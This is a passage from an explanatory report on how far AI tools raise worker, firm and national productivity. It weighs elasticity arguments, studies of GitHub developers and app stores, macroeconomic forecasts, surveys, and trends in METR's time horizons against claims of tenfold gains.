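| 2 | 40% | 36% | 990% | no limit |

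The multiplier has a ceiling when the elasticity e is below 1. As b grows, b^(e − 1) shrinks towards zero, and the multiplier approaches (1 − s)^(1/(e − 1)). The worker spends less and less of her day on the faster work, because she soon has plenty of what it produces and needs more of everything else. Eventually she spends almost her whole day on the other work, so speeding up the fast part further saves her almost no time.

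When e is above 1, b^(e − 1) grows without limit as b increases. She moves more of her day into the faster work and lets it replace the rest, until the speed-up applies to almost everything she does. When e is exactly 1, her output has no ceiling either, but it can grow extremely slowly. If AI speeds up 10% of her work, it would have to make that work ten billion times faster to raise her total output tenfold.

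The elasticity matters enormously for large gains, as the 100x column shows, but hardly matters for small ones. Cunningham calculates that a 1.1x speed-up on half the work raises output by 4.8% if e is 0 and by 5.0% if e is 2, a difference no experiment could detect. So a trial that finds a small gain provides little evidence about the elasticity, the number that a projection to 10x most depends on.

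The elasticity e may also change as the work takes less time. Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when time savings are large, and would rather measure how much time people spend on a task at each speed. He guesses that the work language models do for him is mostly a substitute for his other work, which by itself would favour a large gain. But much of it consists of Cadillac tasks, which took up almost none of his time before.

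### Weak links

The idea that one badly done task can hold back everything else goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named it in 1993 after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones developed it in 2011 as "weak links" to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Jones and Tonetti use the term for an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

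*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers. People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

This example is stronger evidence against a high elasticity than for a low one. Suppose computing was 3% of the work to begin with. With an elasticity of 2, making it 100 million times faster would multiply output by three million, which plainly hasn't happened. But with an elasticity of 1, output would grow only 1.7x, even though that elasticity puts no ceiling on the gain.

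In their talk, as summarized by Princeton (2026), Jones and Tonetti also say that unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy. That follows if software remains a product like any other. But people who expect 10x gains have in mind software that could do the work of lawyers and engineers, which would speed up far more than 2% of the economy.

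Some people argue that the elasticity is well above 1. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* discusses a model in which remote work easily replaces work that can't be done remotely, so a huge supply of AI workers for remote jobs would raise total output enormously. The comment argues that today's overall elasticity can't show whether there is a bottleneck, because it combines many different tasks. For example, a heating company might easily replace half of its home visits with video calls. We might estimate a high elasticity from this, but that wouldn't show that the company could replace the visits in which someone fits a boiler.

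### From lines of code to releases

Software is a good place to test for weak links because programmers' work passes through several stages that leave public records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. It studied three generations of AI tools. The first was autocomplete of the kind Copilot offered in 2022. The second was supervised agents, such as Claude Code as most people used it in 2025, which write and edit code while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

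Public records and internal Microsoft data showed when each developer started using a tool. The researchers matched most of these adopters with people who had been about as active exactly one year earlier and never adopted any of the tools in the study. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. They also required the matched developers to have been active on the same date or in the same week, since people often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period.

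The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program ready for people to use.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
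| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3x |

Productivity appears to have already reached 10x when measured in lines of code, but nearly all of that gain disappears when measured in releases. Part of the drop is probably because AI writes longer code for the same job, though that can't explain why commits rise to 2.8x and releases only to 1.3x.

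The 17.3x and 1.3x multipliers come from adding up three separate estimates, and no group of developers was observed at either level. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022. The estimates for autonomous agents have no matched comparison group, because nobody had agent commits before adoption. The 1.3x excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish a release themselves, although their pull requests may well help people publish more.

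Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. Demirer and colleagues counted how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, whoever published it. If one member of a ten-person project doubles her output and the others don't change, the project produces only a tenth more, and its release schedule may not change. Each release could also contain more improvements than before. The true gain in finished software may therefore be larger than 1.3x, or smaller if quality fell, which the researchers could judge only indirectly.

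The gains differ widely between developers. The averages count each person's percentage change equally, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Commits rose by only 12% among the tenth with the most commits, and releases didn't rise at all among the tenth with the most releases. Most claims of 10x are about professional engineers, who probably resemble the busiest developers more than the average one.

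To check whether the busy period, rather than the tool, explained the gains, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no clear lasting gain in commits. Those who adopted Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits in the long run, far below the 109% for supervised agents. So the agents probably caused most of the increase in commits among developers who adopted them.

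The case is weaker for autocomplete. Docker adopters wrote 183% more lines of code and had 12% more releases, compared with 228% and 10% for autocomplete adopters. Docker may make people more productive, so the comparison doesn't prove that autocomplete had no effect. But a much larger increase in code than in releases is evidently not unique to AI.

### How they arrive at an elasticity of 0.25

In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Lines of code become a working file only when someone fits them together, for instance, and pull requests become a release only when someone reviews and merges them. If the output of one stage rises by a factor of A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

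(w·A^k + (1 − w))^(1/k), where k = (e − 1)/e

and w is the weight on the earlier stage's output. The researchers looked for the values of w and e that best reproduced the autocomplete column of the table. They used autocomplete alone because it helps only with writing code, whereas agents also help at later stages.

The best fit put w at about 0.75 and the elasticity, e, at about 0.25. Starting from the measured 3.28x for lines of code, these values predict 1.54x for files, against a measured 1.51x. Repeating the step four more times gives 1.09x for releases, against a measured 1.10x. The fitted elasticity is low mainly because most of the gain disappears between lines and files, with much less lost at each later stage. If extra code could easily replace human effort, the loss would be spread more evenly.

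With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. This estimate rests on six numbers from 2022, one of which is the starting point, and assumes that w and e are the same at every stage. The large drop between lines and files could partly be due to longer code. Demirer and colleagues doubt this because developers choose whether to accept each autocomplete suggestion, but people can accept wordy suggestions too. The figures for Docker, which doesn't write code, also follow a broadly similar pattern.

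The researchers describe the model as highly stylised and the result as suggestive. The evidence that gains shrink on the way to a release is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.25.

### More apps, but no more use

A release has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

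The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after release. They measured use by downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and by ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

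The new apps may be worse, because building an app that people want takes testing and revision, and AI may help less with those. Or the apps may be just as good, but people have limited time to look for them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they had barely a year of data since agents became common. Either way, doubling the number of apps has not so far doubled what users get from them. If people's attention is the limit, making developers even faster won't remove it.

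These stores sell mostly to consumers, and the study doesn't cover software that runs inside companies. That is much of the world's software, and its programmers may already know who needs it. The study's GitHub data also come only from public projects. In November 2025, public records showed only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although they captured 73% of those people's use of it.

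### Moving the bottleneck

Where human review limits the gains, that limit could rise if AI did the reviewing. Agents already seem to help with more than writing code. The model fitted to autocomplete predicts that supervised agents would raise releases by about 9% if they only wrote more code, but the measured rise was 20%. Autonomous agents raise pull requests more than commits because they prepare the pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over later stages.

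By their formula, help at a late stage raises releases far more than help at an early one. Doubling the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, more than twice the gain from unlimited lines of code. An AI reviewer that people could trust might therefore raise output more than another large improvement in writing code.

Developers disagree about whether to let AI take over review. The programmer Christoph Nakazawa now checks handwritten code more closely than code from agents, and would rather add changes directly to a project. He thinks teams lose most of the speed they gain from AI once they start passing pull requests around, and that companies will have to change drastically to keep it. A developer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland also finds that review has become the bottleneck, but wants people to get better at reviewing and to stay in charge of it.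 The disagreement is partly about how often agents make serious mistakes and how much harm a mistake would do. A team that makes a game can skip review with less risk than one that makes software for a hospital.

Companies can also keep the human stages and put more people on them. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested making teams smaller and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The gain can be large. Suppose five people write code and five review it, and each reviewer can handle one writer's code. If AI writes all the code instantly but everyone keeps their old job, the company ships no more than before, because the five reviewers are already busy. If the five writers become reviewers, it ships twice as much.

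This is also why we can't put the elasticity of 0.25 directly into Cunningham's formula. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at each stage fixed, while Cunningham lets people move their time to where it is most useful. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25 and AI supplies an unlimited amount of an input with a weight of one half. Output can then rise to at most 1.26x if effort is fixed. If people can move their time, the limit in this example is 2.5x, which is much higher but still well below 10x.

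The 2.5x is also calculated as if anyone could do any job. Coders may need months to learn to review an unfamiliar system well, and fewer of them could take over from the person who decides what to build. The study followed people for only about 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, so its results would leave out much of the gains from a slower reorganisation.

### Shares that change

Every ceiling so far is calculated from the share of work that AI can speed up at a particular time. As AI learns to do more, that share and the ceiling both rise. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026), a reply to Jones, argues that he assumes a fixed set of tasks, and that the elasticity stops mattering once AI can do the weak links too. The arithmetic supports the second point, because if AI speeds up all of the work, the multiplier is b, whatever the elasticity.

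Jones would agree with the arithmetic, because he also thinks large gains will come once the vast majority of weak links are gone. He disagrees about how long this will take. In Amdahl's formula, the ceiling doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining work. If AI starts with none of the work, the ceiling passes 10x after four such steps and 100x after seven. The later steps may well be slower if the remaining work is the part that needs the most judgement or depends on other people.

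The share can change even if AI learns nothing new, because people may take on bigger problems. Engineers answered Amdahl's law this way, after many people had thought it made computers with large numbers of processors pointless. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs spent 0.4 to 0.8% of their time on steps that had to run in sequence. Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 200x even with the lower of those figures.

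Gustafson explained that people use a machine a thousand times more powerful to run a much larger problem rather than the same one, and that the steps that must run in sequence hardly grow as the problem gets larger. An engineer with AI might likewise attempt a much more ambitious project while spending the same four hours a day in meetings.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two results differ because one uses the sequential share of the running time on a single processor and the other uses the share on many. For example, a program running on ten processors might spend 60% of its time on sequential work and 40% on parallel work. On one processor, the parallel part would take ten times as long, so the whole program would take 4.6 times as long. Putting the 60% into Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only 1.6x. But on one processor the sequential part takes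 up only 13% of the time, and with that share the formula also gives 4.6x.

The same mistake is easy to make with people. If a worker says that AI helps with 40% of what she does, she usually means 40% of her time now that she uses AI. Without AI, those tasks would take a larger share of her time. In Cunningham's example, AI speeds up 10% of the work by 5x, and tasks are done in fixed proportions. The productivity gain is 8.7% if the 10% describes her time before AI and 40% if it describes her time now.

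But Gustafson's speed-up compares the time for the new, larger problem with and without the extra processors. The equivalent for a worker is uplift on new tasks, which was 50.5x for the engineer with a 100x speed-up, though the value of her output rose only tenfold. The value of a bigger project depends on the kind of work. A physicist who can simulate a fluid in a thousand times more detail may learn something that no smaller simulation could show, while an app with a thousand times more code may still have few users.

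## Gains in firms and national economies

AI speeds up only some of the work in an economy, so economists forecast its national effect by weighting the gain by the share of the economy it affects. Most start from Hulten's 1978 theorem, under which a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output by that gain times the part's share of the economy. Haskel (2025), in *AI and productivity*, quotes an example from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive on average, and cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%.

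### One formula, two forecasts

That example assumes that AI helps with all cognitive work. More detailed forecasts multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks worth automating, and then by the average cost saving. Because the savings are on labour, economists also multiply by labour's share of the value produced. The result is the predicted rise in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain.

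In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to forecast a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web tool updated in November 2026, shows their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
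|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the disagreements multiply.

Acemoglu's inputs come from a handful of studies. The 23% is from research on computer vision, not language models. The 27% is the average of the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment on writing tasks such as press releases and the 14% gain in an earlier version of the customer support study. His forecast for the whole US economy therefore depends heavily on two early studies of generative AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows Acemoglu's framework but estimates that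 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, almost twice his figure.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that the forecast leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do, not gains from new products or faster scientific discovery.

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published three newer scenarios in 2026. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it in 60% of the cases where it could help, and each use makes the work about 2.2 times as productive. Total factor productivity then rises by 13.4% in the six years to 2030, a multiplier of 1.13x.

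None of these forecasts is close to 10x, but the formula in the table couldn't have produced 10x. Even if AI could do every task, every task were worth automating, and the saving were 100%, the formula would give a gain of only 57% with Aghion and Bunel's labour share. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and becomes unreliable long before that point. The forecasts are reasonable evidence about what 2024-level AI would do for an economy, but they can't rule out much larger gains from much better AI.

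### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* used 100,000 conversations between users and Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and the average time saving was 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

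Anthropic sorted the tasks into the categories of O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. It weighted each category by workers' time and wages, and assumed no gain in categories where it saw no use. METR summarises the calculation as follows. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, measured by wages, and

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

where ln 5 is the natural logarithm of the speed-up. This is the case in which the elasticity of substitution is 1, and it gives a multiplier of 5^0.11, or about 1.19x. Spread over the ten years that Anthropic allows for everyone to adopt AI, the gain is 1.8% a year. US labour productivity has grown at about that rate since 2019, so growth would roughly double. The equivalent for total factor productivity is about 1.1% a year, compared with 0.07% in Acemoglu's forecast and 0.68% in Aghion and Bunel's.

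Claude's time estimates are informative but rough. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time taken. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude, which saw only a title and description, and 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. A more serious problem is that the conversations don't show how long people spent checking and correcting the answers. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings. It later cut its estimate from 1.8% to about 1.0% a year to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*.

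METR objects that the requests people bring to Claude aren't typical of their work, and this objection would hold even if every time estimate were exact. One O*NET category covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, and the calculation applies the fivefold speed-up to all of that work. Nobody has measured what fraction of the time in each category the speed-up applies to, but if it were a quarter, the total gain would be about 4.5% instead of 19%.

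Estimates based on old tasks are normally too low, but METR thinks this one is probably too high. Anthropic suggests the estimate could turn out to be an approximate lower bound, but only because the company expects models to improve.

### What executives report

All these forecasts concern future gains. To find out what firms have gained so far, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central bank panels. The executives' past forecasts of their own sales and employment have been fairly accurate.

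Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives reported an average gain of 0.29% and expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected 2.3%.

The averages are approximate. Executives chose from five answers, the highest of which was a gain of more than 5%, and the researchers counted that answer as 7.5%. A firm that had become ten times as productive would also have counted as 7.5%. If one firm in 1,000 had done so, counting its full gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to the average, three times the reported gain. So the survey is good evidence that most firms have gained little, but it can't show whether a few have gained enormously.

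The gains are small partly because people don't use AI much. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week, and American employees in a parallel survey used it for about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled a person's speed for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, their output would rise by at most 4.5%. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption at American firms was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

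### Earnings and hours in Denmark

With Danish records, researchers can look for effects without relying on workers' impressions of their own productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including software development, law and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT arrived for workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who didn't.

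They found almost no difference in earnings or hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the confidence intervals exclude average effects of more than 2% on either. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, since an employer can keep most of the proceeds when a worker produces more. But in an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of only 3%, so employers had little to pass on. A more serious limitation is that the records end in December 2024, before coding agents were common. The study therefore provides good evidence about chatbots but hardly any about the tools behind the largest claims of productivity gains.

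### National statistics

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examine later data from the United States in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November. They did most of the analysis in June and conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

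Even if AI had caused the whole increase, the economy would be nowhere near a tenfold gain. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* considers a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which would make GDP per head 7% higher after a decade. The extra 0.7 percentage points a year would take more than 300 years to multiply output by 10. To reach 10x in a decade, productivity would have to grow by 26% a year.

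Other evidence is mixed. Highfill and Samuels (2026) analyzed industry data for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and found that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed the model (*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses (*Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

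A single year of strong productivity growth can also mislead. In 2025 the American economy grew by 2.2% while employment grew by only 0.1%, so output per worker apparently rose by about 2%. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that economic growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

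Software engineering has some of the largest measured gains. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, a September working paper by Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026), examines how much those gains contribute to the whole economy. Hulten's theorem gives a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of the American economy, and Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied developers' releases by 1.3 and their commits by 2.8. The national gain would be about 0.5% if releases are the better measure of output, and about 2% if commits are. Either gain would be hard to detect in GDP figures if it were spread over several years. This estimate leaves out any gains to other industries from better software, which could matter more than the gains in software itself.

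National totals are also weak evidence against claims of large gains at a few companies. If firms employing one worker in 10,000 became ten times as productive, national output would rise by only about 0.1%. The totals show that tenfold gains were not widespread by 2026, but Anthropic could have had one without a noticeable effect on GDP.

### Lost gains or late gains

Gains on single tasks are often in the tens of percent, while the effect on national productivity is close to zero. One explanation is that work AI hasn't sped up absorbs the gains. Chen and Stratton saw this at firms that adopted coding agents, where code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

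In most of the early experiments, the least skilled people gained the most from AI, but Imas notes that skilled and experienced people may be more likely to use it when people can choose whether to. If so, the average gain in an experiment overstates the average gain among people who choose to use AI.

The other explanation is that the gains are real but delayed. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), a technology such as electricity or computing raises productivity only after firms have redesigned their processes, trained their staff and developed new software. This work takes time and money but produces little that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity may fall at first, then rise as the investments mature. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

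Suppose a firm of 100 people adopts an AI tool that makes everyone 8% more productive, and assigns five of them to redesign how the firm works. The other 95 produce as much as 102.6 people did before, so the firm appears to have gained only 2.6%. Once the five finish the redesign and return to their old jobs, the gain rises to 8%, plus whatever the redesign has added.

Computers are a good precedent for such a delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth later roughly doubled between 1995 and 2004. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says a minimal effect on aggregate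 productivity is unsurprising while adoption is low.

Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark is in the early part of a J-curve. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that actively promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with 8% at workplaces that didn't. The new tasks included checking AI output and writing policies for its use. But earnings and hours had not changed, even at workplaces that encouraged use and provided their own chatbots and training. This is some evidence against quick gains from reorganising, though two years may be too short for gains to appear.

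Firms may not have invested much yet. Most American adopters rent AI from outside providers and have added little capital of their own, according to an article from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, on a survey by Baslandze and colleagues. If firms have barely started to reorganise, their gains could still be ahead, but hidden investment can't explain much missing output today. However, capital figures may leave out some investment, such as the hours staff spend learning new tools.

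### Data that could separate the two

Both explanations fit the national totals so far, so data on individual firms would be more useful for telling them apart. If the gains are late, the earliest adopters' productivity lead over similar firms should widen for years. If bottlenecks absorb the gains, that lead should level off soon after adoption. Testing this requires revenue and staff numbers for both the early adopters and the similar firms. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't yet run this test in Denmark because the firm accounts available to them ended in 2022.

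Researchers could also record how many hours staff spend on training and redesign. If the J-curve explanation is right, these hours will be high at first, then fall as output rises. In software, review times at early adopters should come back down while releases increase. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so by early 2029 they can compare the 1.4% gain executives expected with the gain their firms report.

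### Why a lag does not establish 10x

Even if the J-curve explanation is right about the timing of the gain, it implies very little about its size. Delayed gains of 7% and 900% can both look like nothing in the early years. The computer boom did bring a gain after a delay, but the extra growth from 1995 to 2004 added up to something like 15%.

Firms also cannot be hiding a tenfold gain behind their investments. If each worker could produce ten times as much, but a firm of 100 people had the same measured output as before, 90 of them would have to be reorganising the firm. That is hard to reconcile with executives and employees using AI for less than two hours a week.

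Anthropic's estimate of a 1.19x total gain already assumes that everyone has adopted the Claude models of 2025 for the tasks in its sample, so waiting longer would not increase it. For the same formula to give 10x, AI would have to make half of all work (measured by wages) 100 times faster, or all work ten times faster. Reorganisation could help by bringing AI into more of the work, but most of the increase would have to come from better models.

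## Extending the trend of past gains

If most of the increase has to come from better models, when anyone reaches 10x depends on how fast the gains grow with each model generation. The best way to measure this would be to run the same trial every year, but nobody has managed to do that. The closest substitutes are a few surveys by Anthropic and METR.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they thought Claude made them 50% more productive, and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company surveyed only 16 people. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% (about 2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x). If only one person answered 700%, the mean without that answer would be about 2.2x.

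The other series comes from METR's survey of technical workers. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

### Working out the dates

Suppose the multiplier grows by the same factor every year. The number of years until it reaches a target is then

years = ln(target ÷ latest multiplier) / ln(yearly growth factor)

METR's first two answers give an annual growth factor of 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.54. At that rate, going from 2x to 10x takes ln(5) / ln(1.54), or about 3.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of answers. The last row counts from March 2026 because the 2.5x was a forecast.

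| Pair of answers | Growth factor per year | Years to 10x | Years to 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 to August 2025: 1.2x to 1.5x | 1.25 | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 to February 2026: 1.5x to 2.52x | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| METR, March 2025 to March 2026: 1.3x to 2x | 1.54 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| METR, March 2026 to March 2027: 2x to 2.5x | 1.25 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Depending on the row, 10x is projected for mid-2027 or early 2034. Even METR's respondents, who answered the same question about all three dates, give either 3.7 or 7.2 years to reach 10x, because they expected growth to slow.

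The assumption of a constant growth factor matters as much as the choice of points. METR's first two answers also fit a multiplier that rises by 0.7 every year. At that rate, the multiplier would take 11 years to reach 10x and 140 years to reach 100x.

If people overestimated their gains in both years by the ratio that METR found in its early-2025 trial, the growth factor would still be 1.54, and 10x would arrive only about a year later. But if people had learned to judge their gains accurately by 2026, and the true multiplier in March 2025 was the 0.84x that the trial measured, growth would have been much faster, and 10x would be less than two years away.

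### Differences between the surveys

The fastest growth in the table comes from comparing an average over 132 people with an average over 16. Anthropic also released a new model between the two, so some of the rise is probably real, but there is no way to tell how much.

The slower growth at Anthropic the year before may have come mostly from staff using Claude for more of their work. They recalled using it for 28% of their daily work in 2024, and used it for 59% in August 2025. That share grew by a factor of 2.1, while their reported productivity gain grew by a factor of 2.5. The share is already above half, so it can't double again.

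The questions also differed, with METR asking about the value of people's work and Anthropic asking about productivity. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would measure uplift on new tasks. In the August survey, staff said that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. If that percentage rises as models improve, reported productivity will rise faster than the value of what people produce.

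Only three of the multipliers in the table (1.5x, 2.52x and METR's 2x) describe the time when people were surveyed. The rest are recollections of earlier periods, except for the 2027 forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5x for 2027 report it then.

### METR's time horizon

A much longer data series covers what AI models can do by themselves. To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

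METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR found in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found that it was about 110 days by November 2026, when the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

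If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold every year. METR's original trend implied that it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. If it starts at 27 hours and grows at the faster rate, it would get there around September 2027.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, taking their failed attempts into account. This could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

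Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts the trend itself. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on problems from their own code than the people METR paid by the hour to set the baseline times. If METR had overestimated every task's length by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But Witkin suspects that METR overestimated the longest tasks the most, because an expert saves little time on a task that takes a minute. In that case the true trend is slower. ErnestScribbler notes that the bias could run the other way if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then be longer than METR estimated and the true trend would be faster. Testing this would take data that METR hasn't released.

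### Why a longer horizon is not a larger multiplier

Over the year to March 2026, the horizon rose about eightfold, while the multiplier in METR's survey rose only from 1.3x to 2x. The reported multiplier therefore rose by about 15% for each doubling of the horizon.

If that relationship continued, going from 2x to 10x would take another 11 doublings of the time horizon, to about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. METR's task suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the relationship, or even the idea of a time horizon, would still hold at that length.

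METR (2026) explains why doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double automation. The model may need half as many interventions from a person, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out. Some tasks are also only worth handing over if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A horizon measured at 50% success is of little use for judging whether a model can take on those tasks.

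The gain also depends on how long a person's tasks are. Suppose an engineer's coding tasks all take less than eight hours. When the agent's horizon goes from 16 hours to 32, it becomes more reliable on her tasks, but she has no tasks over 16 hours for it to take over.

Horizons differ by type of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software, partly because the models processed images poorly. Both horizons were growing at a similar exponential rate, but for years the shorter one would limit the gains of a worker whose job needs both skills.

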